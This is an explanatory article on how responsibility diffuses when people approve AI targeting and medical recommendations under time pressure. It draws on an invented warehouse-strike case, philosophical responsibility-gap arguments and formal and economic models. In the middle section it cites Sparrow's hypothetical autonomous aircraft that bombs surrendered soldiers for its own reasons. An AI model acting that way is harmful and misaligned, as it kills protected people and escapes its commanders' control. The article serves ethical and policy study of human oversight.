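# Diffusion of responsibility when people approve AI recommendations under time pressure

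## Who takes part when a person approves an AI recommendation

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to feel or take less responsibility for an outcome when others share the task. Its best-known form is the bystander effect, in which several people watch an emergency and each leaves it to the others to help. The same tendency can arise in an organisation that acts on advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Hospitals and armies use decision-support systems, software that ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to a person. Nobody carries out a recommendation until that person, the approver, gives formal approval, called a sign-off. The approver relies on people who did their work earlier and elsewhere, including analysts, the data maintainers who keep the records the system uses, the platform vendor that supplies the software, and the model provider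 that supplies the AI model within it.

The US military has taken up such systems quickly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the US admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools can reduce hours or even days of work to seconds. These two promises are in tension, because a final decision needs time to be more than a formality. A congressional commission heard witnesses on military AI in September 2026, after a missile strike on an Iranian school, probably by US forces, had made the matter urgent. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian governance researcher, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times.

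### From a record to an order

In an invented case, an army's intelligence office correctly entered a warehouse on the edge of a foreign town in its database as a military fuel depot five years ago. Two years later the soldiers moved out and a food distributor moved in, but nobody updated the entry. This spring an analyst working through a batch of satellite images labels heavy lorries at the loading bay, which fit a fuel depot and a food distributor equally well. A model combines the entry, the analyst's label and some other signals, and ranks the warehouse fourteenth among 300 candidate targets. The platform shows the top forty on a screen, each with a name, a score and an estimate of civilian harm. The date of the database entry is two clicks further down. A reviewer checks the forty for duplicates and protected sites, the approver signs, and the commander orders the strike.

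| Participant | What they know | What they can change | What they can plausibly say was someone else's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data maintainer | The age and source of the entry, but not who relies on it today | The entry, its date, a warning that it is old | Confirming the site's present use before an attack |
| Image analyst | What the pictures show, but not how much weight the model gives the label | The label and any doubt attached to it | Knowing who occupies the building; choosing targets |
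| Model provider | How the model did in tests, but not the state of the army's records | The model, its documentation, the terms of use | The quality of the customer's data; the decision to act |
| Platform vendor | How the screen sorts and displays entries | What users see first; whether an old record triggers a warning | Errors in the data or the model; the choice of targets |
| Reviewer | The list and the rules for checking it | Whether an entry stays on the list | The truth of the record; the final decision |
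| Approver | The name, score and estimate on the screen, and how many entries remain | Yes, no, or a request for more time | Everything that happened before the entry reached the screen |
| Commander | The military aim and the number of targets ready to strike | The order, the pace, the size of the staff | Checking single targets, which the sign-off should have settled |

Each excuse in the last column is reasonable on its own. The problem, shown in the other two columns, is that the data maintainer knows the entry is old but cannot stop the strike, and the only person here who can stop it, the approver, is unaware of the entry's age.

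IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank analysis of military AI risk, describes a similar chain. The system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of collateral damage. An analyst picks a target and the system generates ways to strike it. A person still authorises the use of force, but the system has already framed the choice. In the warehouse case, the approver chooses among forty entries and is never asked whether number fourteen is a depot. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses with separate problems. The warehouse case involves both, and a mistake made in processing the intelligence appears as fact when the target is nominated.

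Palantir, which makes the US military's Maven Smart System, has given a real-life version of the vendor's excuse in the table. It answered warnings about AI targeting by stating that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian summary of Reuters reporting from March 2026. Maven contains Anthropic's model Claude, according to the same summary, so the vendor and the model provider are separate firms. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). This surely saves time, but it may also remove chances for someone to notice that two databases disagree about a building.

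Civilian cases involve at least as many participants. For a crash involving an automated car, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, list the driver, the manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems, a machine-learning company, the other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, discuss a "digital tumor board", a neural network that uses physicians' past decisions to score breast cancer treatments. Its developers, the technology companies, the hospital and even the patients whose data went into it may all count as participants. Even without AI, the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may have to answer for a bad outcome in a German hospital, depending on the contracts.

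### Five senses of responsibility

A lawyer, a safety investigator and a relative of someone killed in the warehouse could all ask who was responsible and each mean something different. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) build on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish causal responsibility, responsibility for a task or role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Accountability to an institution is a fifth kind. One person often has all five, but they can also be divided among several people.

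Causal responsibility, as distinct from blame, is the share of an outcome that a person's own choice determined. Porter and colleagues use a threshold instead of a share. They count a person as a cause if the person's action was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The clerk who typed the entry for the warehouse five years ago meets that test, because the other conditions would not have led to the strike without it. The clerk meets it even though the entry was true and the clerk has long since left the job.

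Task responsibility consists of the duties that come with a role. Suppose a second reviewer on the night shift also has the duty to check the list, but the day shift sends it on before she arrives. She has task responsibility but no influence on the result. Porter and colleagues want these duties to be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties.

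Moral responsibility further requires that the person was a cause, had a practical chance to act otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a duty or a general standard of care. If the image analyst spots pallets of food beside the lorries, understands what they mean, and keeps quiet because her shift is ending, she is morally responsible even though reporting pallets was not her task, since her instructions covered only vehicles.

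Legal liability has its own rules. Under the common law of negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. An employer can also be liable for an employee's negligence. If a programmer at the platform vendor carelessly disables a warning about old records, the vendor may have to pay damages even if its directors took all reasonable care.

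Finally, accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. A new commander who takes over the day after the strike may have to explain it to a parliamentary inquiry, even though he didn't cause it or do anything wrong. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving blame or resentment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see a particular danger when public bodies rely on outside data analysts, because discretion then moves to people whose work is harder for the public to examine.

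Causing something is necessary but far from sufficient for being morally responsible for it, and people often confuse the two. Porter and colleagues mention that NHS England tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame. The approver suffers most from this confusion because they are the last person to act before the harm, with a visible part in it and a formal duty to prevent it. An approver who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over is in what the literature calls a moral crumple zone, named after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

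### Feeling, finding and meeting the conditions

People tend to use "diffusion of responsibility" for three different failures. People may feel less responsible, investigators may be unable to find out who is responsible, or nobody may meet the conditions for being responsible.

In psychology, diffusion of responsibility refers to what people feel and do before the harm occurs. The reviewer skims entry fourteen because the approver will look at it again, and the approver skims it because the reviewer has already looked. Both may still be fully to blame, since sharing the task explains their carelessness but does not excuse it.

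The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is responsible for a result to which many people contributed. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* recounts that the political theorist Dennis Thompson raised it in 1980 about government officials. After the warehouse strike, an investigator might find that the platform kept no log of which screens the approver opened, and that staff in each office remember the handover differently. Somebody may well be at fault, but nobody can prove it. Some philosophers define the problem more strongly, as more than a lack of evidence. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* quotes the definition by Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors, under which the group can reasonably be held morally responsible but no individual in it can.

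It comes close to a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should answer although no one meets the conditions for being held responsible. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, describes a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under our theories and how much we strongly feel we should assign. Suppose that the data maintainer had no way to learn of the new tenant, the analyst saw only lorries, the model worked as tested, the reviewer followed the rules and the approver's screen gave no access to the record. An investigator with perfect logs would then know what happened and still have nobody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a culpability gap. They also describe three other gaps, in which nobody can explain the decision to those around them, public bodies give citizens no explanation, or the people involved lack the awareness, ability or motivation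 to prevent harm. They add that bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning.

The distinction matters for remedies because better logs help an investigator who cannot tell who did what, but do not help when everyone has a valid excuse. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* proposes a similar split in the concept, between the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and a misalignment of control. Bleher and Braun regard gaps as the result of badly managed diffusion, so in their view an organisation can prevent gaps by assigning duties early.

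"Diffusion" also has a formal meaning that doesn't involve feelings. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count a person as responsible for a bad outcome only if that person could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. They call it diffusion when several people meet this test, and a gap when nobody does. In their example of diffusion, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both meet the test and each can blame the other.

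Their example of the gap is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, the clemency board and the governor must both agree before a prisoner is spared. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so neither is responsible by this test. The gap remains if the board decides first, because the board cannot guarantee that the governor will agree, and the governor cannot overrule the board's refusal.

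The warehouse chain can contain both patterns. The strike needs a yes from both the approver and the commander, so either could have stopped it, as in the factory case. Now suppose a correction to the database needs a proposal from the data maintainer and confirmation from a second office. If the maintainer never proposes the correction, nobody counts as responsible for the outdated entry, because the maintainer could not have guaranteed the correction and the second office had nothing to confirm. Requiring a second signature therefore makes another person responsible for an attack, but can leave nobody responsible for failing to fix a mistake. The test is limited, though, because it ignores what people knew. An approver who glanced at a score counts as just as responsible as one who read the whole file.

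### Deadlines, queues and automation bias

What the approver could have known depends largely on how much time they had. Approvers are under time pressure when they have less time for a decision than they need to check it properly. This pressure has two sources.

Time pressure can come from a deadline on a single decision, such as when a missile launcher is about to drive off and the approver has three minutes. It can also come from a queue. If the approver has an hour for forty entries, that leaves ninety seconds for each. If a proper check (opening the record, finding a recent picture and calling the data maintainer) takes twenty minutes, checking all forty would take more than thirteen hours.

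This difference affects who should be held responsible. The enemy's actions limit the time for deciding on the launcher. The warehouse will stay where it is, and the approver has only ninety seconds because somebody decided how many targets to process in a day and with how many staff. If lack of time excuses the approver in the warehouse case, the next question is whether whoever set the pace is responsible. Porter and colleagues' requirement that a duty be achievable supports this reasoning. Their example of an unrealistic duty is requiring a person to take over a self-driving car instantly.

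Queues are likely to be the more common problem as AI output grows. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had required 2,000 in 2003, so each person now handles a hundred times as much. These headcounts are little evidence of how well either team checked its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists fatigue from tedious oversight and overload from the volume of output among the problems designers should prevent. One of its suggestions is batch review, in which a person sees a finished unit of work as a whole. That makes sense for related changes to a piece of software, but with a batch of forty unrelated buildings, the reviewer risks approving them all at once without deciding on each.

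Incentives can add to the time pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets aims and reviews overall results. It says that people's careers should not suffer when overriding the system lowers their throughput, the number of cases they handle. An approver whose superiors count sign-offs per hour is formally in the loop but has good reason not to review each decision carefully.

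Vendors offer more automation as a solution. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application with optional AI that scans data sources for signs of civilians near a target. The volume of data and the speed of targeting make this extremely difficult to do by hand. Such a scan could well detect the food distributor. If it finds nothing, however, the approver may treat the empty result as clearance.

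Automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or taking the lack of a warning as reassurance, without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users in aviation and monitoring tasks who overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and acted on wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual names for these mistakes, errors of omission and errors of commission. A person who approves the warehouse because the system ranks it fourteenth commits an error of commission, and a reviewer who doesn't check for civilians because no warning appeared commits an error of omission.

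*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a common measure of automation bias that counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then changes that judgment to match a wrong AI output. This measure would miss the warehouse approver, who saw the ranking before forming any view. Time pressure may not always make the bias worse. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) calls automation bias most dangerous when the operator is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that earlier evidence on time pressure is mixed, and suggests that the effect depends on the task and its setting.

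## Philosophical arguments: can a shared decision leave no one responsible?

Moral blame requires knowledge, control and the lack of a valid excuse. According to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, a responsible person knows the particular facts surrounding an action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, frames the same conditions as excuses that go back to Aristotle. Someone whose act or omission helped cause an outcome is responsible for it unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

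A single person has to meet all of these conditions at once. In the warehouse case, the data maintainer had the knowledge and the approver had the power to refuse.

### How seven partial excuses add up

The data maintainer knew that the entry for the warehouse was five years old. If she keeps 9,000 entries and has orders to recheck airfields first, that excuses her for not discovering the food distributor. It is a poor excuse for not giving a warning, because she could have flagged every entry more than three years old in an afternoon. The image analyst labelled the lorries correctly. Her form had no field for doubt, but she could have reported any doubt by phone. The model provider's engineers never saw the army's records, but they knew that customers' records go out of date.

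The platform vendor's designers put the date two clicks down because users had complained about clutter. The reviewer followed the rules, which covered duplicates and protected sites, and the entry was neither. The approver had the power to refuse but only ninety seconds to find a reason, and could have asked for more time on one entry, or on three, but hardly on all forty. The commander who set this pace relied on the sign-off for its intended purpose of catching mistakes.

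If all these excuses hold completely, nobody is to blame. More often each holds in part, so all seven people did something slightly wrong and may each deserve only a mild reprimand. If thirty people died in the warehouse, their relatives can fairly complain that nobody has answered for the deaths. Seven people are at fault, so this isn't strictly a responsibility gap, but the blame is far smaller than the harm.

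### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, rejects the two usual solutions to the problem of many hands. Hierarchical responsibility puts the blame on whoever is at the top, and collective responsibility puts it on the group. Either way, the blame a person receives has little to do with what they did. Under collective responsibility, a clerk who protested against a decision would share the blame with the colleague who pushed it through.

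Thompson prefers to examine each person's own contribution and is strict about excuses. One common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In a large organisation this is often true, because another officer would have been in the approver's position. But that officer could give the same excuse, and so could the next, so accepting it from one person would mean accepting it from everyone. Thompson therefore sets aside any other act that would have been enough to produce the outcome, and counts a person's act as a cause if the outcome would then not have happened without it.

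Thompson is nearly as strict about ignorance. He thinks we can reject an executive's plea of ignorance if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they had no reason to foresee the particular mistake. One of his examples is a workplace with strong incentives to finish the job as fast as possible. This reasoning counts against the approver, who knew how little could be done in ninety seconds, and more heavily against the commander, who was responsible for the hurry.

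Officials who say they were compelled to act usually mean that they did not choose their options. Aristotle's sea captain must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, but he still decides which to do. Similarly, the approver is responsible for approving the recommendation rather than rejecting it, but not for the lack of time to find out more. Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for "the deaths at the warehouse" as a whole, but a particular designer is clearly responsible for hiding the date.

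Thompson concedes that even after all this, the harm often exceeds the combined faults of the individuals. His remedy is to make named people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would monitor its structure, recommend changes, and take the blame if they failed to do so. In the warehouse army, such an office might count how many database entries are out of date and how many sign-offs take less than two minutes. Thompson sees two difficulties. The overseers have to be independent but also need knowledge that comes from close ties to insiders, and solving the problem of many hands this way requires involving more people. The remedy is also aimed at preventing future harm, so it offers little to the victims of the first strike.

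Sometimes nobody is blamed because investigators prefer not to blame anyone. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. An official report that names nobody is therefore weak evidence that nobody was responsible.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) summarise her work, it is one of four barriers to accountability. Another is treating software bugs as unavoidable, which lets developers dismiss their errors. People also blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and technology companies own their software without accepting liability for it. All four could appear after the warehouse strike. The vendor's engineers might call the missing warning a bug of the sort every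 large program contains. The approver might point out that the system ranked the building fourteenth, and the vendor might keep its licence fees while the army compensates the families. Many hands is the only one of the four that raises the possibility that nobody was responsible, since the other three are ways of avoiding a responsibility that somebody has.

### The responsibility gap in Matthias and Sparrow

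Thompson expected a careful search to turn up responsible individuals in many cases. Matthias argued that with some machines there would be nobody to find. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible only for what they can control.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't.
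3. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour.
4. Human supervision cannot make up for this if the machine has better information than the supervisor or works too fast.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and Matthias argues that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

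Matthias considers sign-off as a solution in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the software is meant for places that have no expert, and nobody would need it if every machine could have one. Armies that use decision-support systems have experts, but those experts have too little time. A weaker version of his point still applies, because an army that spent twenty minutes properly checking each of the forty entries would gain much less from the system's speed.

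Matthias's third step does not fit the warehouse case, because the model need not have learned anything after delivery and the mistake came from an old record. The case for a responsibility gap at the sign-off therefore depends on the claim that supervision is impossible. That claim is too strong here, because the army could have supervised its system by hiring more people or attacking fewer targets.

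Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument about autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. His first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe this to our enemies as a minimal form of respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. His second premise is that nobody can justly be held responsible when a truly autonomous weapon kills, because the designers and the commanding officer did not make its decision and a machine cannot be punished. Sparrow admits that we could insist on blaming the officer, but only by sometimes holding the officer entirely responsible for actions beyond their control (quoted in Danaher, 2017,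 *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He concludes that it is wrong to use weapons for which nobody can typically be held responsible, though occasional accidents for which nobody is to blame do not make a weapon unethical.

Sparrow accepts that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He doubts that this would last, because the tempo of battle keeps increasing and a human operator would eventually become a disadvantage. In his scenario, humans stop approving each decision, whereas in the warehouse case the approver remains but has less chance to find things out because of the tempo. This raises some of his worry about the officer again, since the approver would be held responsible for a mistake they had little chance to detect. However, the approver could still refuse, which Sparrow's officer cannot do once the aircraft is on its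 way.

### Which gaps a sign-off can close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both Matthias and Sparrow for looking only at blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, which helps show more exactly what an army gets from a signature.

A culpability gap occurs when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly avoid blame will have less incentive to be careful. Requiring someone to sign off on a decision prevents this gap only if the approver has the time and access needed for a real check. Otherwise, the signature identifies someone who lacked the knowledge or control that would justify blaming them.

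Moral accountability, in their sense, is the everyday duty to explain our actions to people who ask. Their example of the gap is a doctor who uses a deep-learning system and cannot give the patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The sign-off gives the family someone to ask, but if the approver can only reply that the warehouse had a high score, the family still doesn't know why the building was on the list.

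Public accountability is a similar duty that officials owe to a forum such as a parliament. Case managers who met citizens in person used to have discretion that outside data analysts now hold. In some US states, contractors could not or would not explain why the systems that allocated welfare benefits failed. A sign-off helps most with this gap, because a committee can summon the approver. The committee will still have to summon the data maintainer and the vendor to learn how the warehouse came to appear on the screen.

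The last of the four gaps concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention soldiers who know that they must use an AI weapon lawfully, but lack the training to do so or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. A sign-off makes the approver's duty clear, but it could also weaken the data maintainer's and the reviewer's sense of duty if they come to see prevention as the approver's job.

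### Replies to the gap argument

The philosopher Daniel Tigard called a 2021 paper *There is no techno-responsibility gap*, and Peter Königs asked in the title of a 2022 paper what the problem with such gaps is. These are different challenges, because we could accept that gaps exist and still deny that they matter.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted some gaps in responsibility in 2016. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and we tolerate this without finding someone to blame. Simpson and Müller think we can treat AI the same way if it lowers the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, whereas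 people disagree about what it involves for AI. This is a good objection in the case of sign-offs, because nobody can say whether ninety seconds was reasonable until somebody decides how long a proper check takes.

Those who deny a responsibility gap can argue that whoever deploys a system they cannot check is responsible for that choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him for the crash because he chose to drive. A commander who knows that his staff cannot check forty targets in an hour, and orders forty anyway, has knowledge and control when he gives the order. (Whether this is also recklessness in criminal law is a separate question.) Matthias anticipates part of this argument. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without warning customers of the dangers, but he separates this from responsibility for what the lift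 did on a particular day.

That separation seems unconvincing when the harm is just what one would expect from the earlier choice. It is more plausible when the earlier choice was reasonable. A hospital with a single pathologist for a whole province may do better with imperfect software than without it, and an unlucky patient would then have nobody to blame. The reply also faces the problem of many hands again, because the ministry bought the system, the legislature paid for it, and a general decided on the number of targets. Thompson notes the same problem with the designers of organisations, since some have left and those who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it. Still, the deployers had months to think, so unlike the approver they can't plead lack of time.

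Another reply is that several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If two men push a car over a cliff with someone inside, each is fully to blame for the death. Similarly, an approver who carelessly signs is no less blameworthy because the commander was careless too. On this view, AI may leave us with too many responsible people instead of too few. Braham and van Hees (2009) similarly argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have too quickly inferred shortfalls in individual responsibility from the fact that people acted together.

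The idea that blame is not a fixed sum is a good answer to anyone who thinks that sharing a decision divides the blame for it. It doesn't help when everyone has a complete excuse, because adding more people to the chain doesn't give any of them the missing knowledge. It also doesn't make seven small faults add up to a large one, and it leaves open whether the total blame matches the harm.

Military ethicists have proposed that institutions assign responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility and can do so for autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high rank could accept responsibility for a machine's actions in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility.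 A general who had done this before the warehouse strike would owe the families an explanation and perhaps his resignation, so someone would be publicly accountable. Whether he deserved blame would still depend on what he knew and could have done, because accepting responsibility in advance does not by itself make someone guilty.

### A theorem about shared decisions

The mathematical literature on this question concerns which decision procedures can avoid shared responsibility altogether. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, represent a procedure as a tree in which one person chooses at each branching point and every path ends in an outcome. They use the same test as Jiang and Naumov, which is whether a person could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A procedure allows diffusion if at least two people meet this test at the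 same ending.

Naumov and Tao work backwards from the outcomes to find out who meets the test. Let win(a, S) be the set of points from which person a can guarantee an outcome in the set S.

- An ending belongs to win(a, S) if its outcome is in S.
- A point where a chooses belongs to it if at least one of the next points does.
- A point where someone else chooses belongs to it only if all of the next points do.

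A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, they could have guaranteed a different outcome.

The last two people in the warehouse chain are the approver and the commander. The approver can refuse, which ends the process, or sign, in which case the commander either declines or orders the strike.

| Ending | Could the approver have guaranteed the opposite? | Could the commander? | Responsible |
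|---|---|---|---|
| Approver refuses, no strike | No, the commander might have declined | No, he cannot override a refusal | Nobody |
| Approver signs, commander declines, no strike | No, for the same reason | Yes, by ordering the strike | Commander |
| Approver signs, commander orders, strike | Yes, by refusing | Yes, by declining | Both |

This small tree contains a responsibility gap, a case of sole responsibility and a case of diffusion. It has the same structure as lawmaking in three of the American colonies, where an assembly passed bills and the English king could veto them.

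Naumov and Tao define a dictator as someone who can, from the start, guarantee whichever possible outcome they choose, whatever the others do. They prove that a two-person procedure that never allows diffusion must have a dictator. With more people, a procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every path reaches a point where one person alone can bring about any of the outcomes.

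The proof for the general case first simplifies the tree, for example by merging two consecutive choices by the same person. A relation called bisimulation pairs the points of the old tree with those of the new one and ensures that everyone keeps the same powers and responsibilities. Naumov and Tao then study the smallest tree equivalent to the original. Suppose one person in it can end the process early with outcome X, while a different person further along chooses between Y and Z. If the process ends in Y, the first person could have prevented it by choosing X and the second by choosing Z. Both are responsible, which is diffusion. A tree without diffusion therefore has no early exits. A similar argument shows that whoever makes the last choice on a path must have every outcome available, which makes that person the elected dictator. In the warehouse tree, the approver's power to refuse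 is an early exit.

The proof of the two-person theorem treats the procedure as a game won by whoever becomes dictator first. In a finite two-player game where both players see every move and one must win, one player always has a winning strategy. That player can guarantee getting the power to decide, and is therefore a dictator from the start.

For an approver and a commander, this means the army can avoid diffusion only by letting one of them decide alone. It could turn the sign-off into advice that the commander may ignore, or let the approver's signature trigger the strike. With three people, a duty officer could instead assign each target to one of two commanders, who then decides alone. Neither commander is a dictator at the start, because the officer might choose the other one, but each is solely responsible for the targets he receives.

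Responsibility can be diffused even when power is concentrated. In Naumov and Tao's simplified model of the US Constitution, Congress is a "dictator" because it can kill any bill and override any veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

The companion paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), examines when a procedure can leave nobody responsible. For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows all earlier moves, Naumov and Tao show that elected dictatorships are exactly the procedures without gaps. Together with the result on diffusion, this implies that an army that removed all diffusion from a step-by-step yes-or-no procedure would also remove all gaps. The steps matter because a secret majority vote can avoid diffusion and still leave a gap. No single member of a three-person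 committee can guarantee either result, so none of them is responsible. In one of the paper's examples, a dean who hands an unpopular decision to such a committee remains responsible for whatever it decides, because she could have made the decision herself.

The paper also shows how narrow this idea of responsibility is. To launch a Minuteman missile, the President has to give the order and two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment. After a launch, all three are responsible. But if the country comes under nuclear attack and the President declines to retaliate, Naumov and Tao count nobody as responsible for the lack of a response, because the President could not have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys. Most people would surely hold the President responsible. Naumov and Tao acknowledge that the President is responsible in another sense, that of "seeing to it"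 that something does not happen.

### Does the theorem fit a sign-off?

The theorem on diffusion assumes that people act one after another, that chance plays no part, and that everyone knows what happened before their turn. An approval chain is roughly sequential, but the people in it rarely know everything that happened earlier. In the warehouse case, for example, the approver doesn't know that nobody updated the entry. Diffusion in this formal sense isn't necessarily harmful. Naumov and Tao warn that it might produce a bystander effect or a circle of blame, but experiments would have to show whether people become careless when two of them can stop a strike. If blame isn't a fixed amount divided among those responsible, having two responsible people could be an advantage.

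The companion paper relaxes the assumption about knowledge. In its example, Alice hides a long and a short straw in her hand and Bob draws one. He could have drawn the other straw, but it would be odd to blame him, because he didn't know which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore count a person as responsible only if they also knew how to achieve the other outcome.

Whether the approver meets this stricter condition depends on how we describe the outcome. If the outcome is that civilians died, the approver is responsible, because they knew that refusing would prevent it. But an approver who refused every entry for this reason would be useless to the army. If the outcome is instead a wrong decision, either attacking a civilian building or sparing a real depot, the approver is not responsible. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the approver, like Bob, knew of no way to guarantee the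 right decision.

More time changes this result. Suppose the approver's answer is final and a twenty-minute check always reveals who occupies the building. An approver with twenty minutes knows they can guarantee the right decision by checking first, and is responsible if they don't. If the commander cuts the time to ninety seconds, the approver no longer has this option and so is not responsible.

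By the same formal test, however, the commander isn't responsible for the mistake either, although he is the most to blame according to the argument about deployment. Even if he had allowed twenty minutes, the approver might still have skipped the check, so the commander could not have guaranteed the right decision. The data maintainer could not have guaranteed it either, because an approver can misjudge a correct entry. To hold the commander responsible, we need a principle under which people are responsible for making a mistake much more likely, even if they could not have ruled it out.

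## Economic models: why shared liability and short time reduce checking

Economic models can account for a commander who only makes mistakes more likely, because they use probabilities. They start from what each person gains or loses by taking care.

### How long an approver will check

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An approver can check a recommendation for t minutes before signing or refusing. If the recommendation contains an error, the chance of finding it is

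1 − exp(−t/T)

where T stands for how hard errors are to find. With T = 5, the first five minutes find 63% of errors and the next five bring the total to only 86%, because the obvious mistakes come to light first.

Let M be the expected loss if nobody checks, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. The approver bears a share s of this loss, in fines, a damaged career or anything else they would rather avoid, and each minute of checking costs them c. Their total expected cost is

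s × M × exp(−t/T) + c × t

Another minute is worth spending as long as it lowers the first term by more than c. The approver therefore does best to stop at

t = T × ln(sM / cT)

or not to start at all if this is negative. With T = 5 and M = 100, the results are as follows.

| Share of the loss (s) | Cost of a minute (c) | Minutes of checking | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 95% |
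| 0.2 | 1 | 6.9 | 75% |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The fraction of errors that the approver misses is cT/(sM), so halving the approver's share of liability (s) or doubling the cost of a minute (c) doubles the misses. The approver still checks fairly well under shared liability or time pressure alone, but stops checking under both because even the first minute is no longer worth its cost.

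Whether eight minutes is the right amount of checking depends on why the approver is under time pressure. It may be right if the target is a missile launcher about to drive off, since a longer check could let it escape. If the pressure comes from superiors who count sign-offs, the approver protects their own career by hurrying while other people bear the risk.

In the warehouse case, the approver doesn't choose t. With ninety seconds per entry, an approver in this model finds 26% of errors, even if they bear the whole loss. Better information could reduce the expected loss. Suppose ten of the forty entries are old, with M = 100, and thirty are recent, with M = 10. An approver who can see the dates should spend the whole hour on the old entries, at six minutes each. They would find 70% of the errors in those entries, and the total expected loss would be more than a third lower than if they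 spread the time evenly. The platform vendor removed this option by putting the date two clicks down.

The best way to divide checking time also depends on how much each extra minute reveals. If it takes at least twenty minutes to find out who occupies a building, spending ninety seconds on each of forty entries finds nothing. The approver would do better to check three entries properly and report that nobody has checked the other thirty-seven.

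### Splitting the loss among several parties

Economists use "moral hazard" for the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the cost. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed joint work in which nobody can observe how hard each person worked. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the main theorem and its proof.

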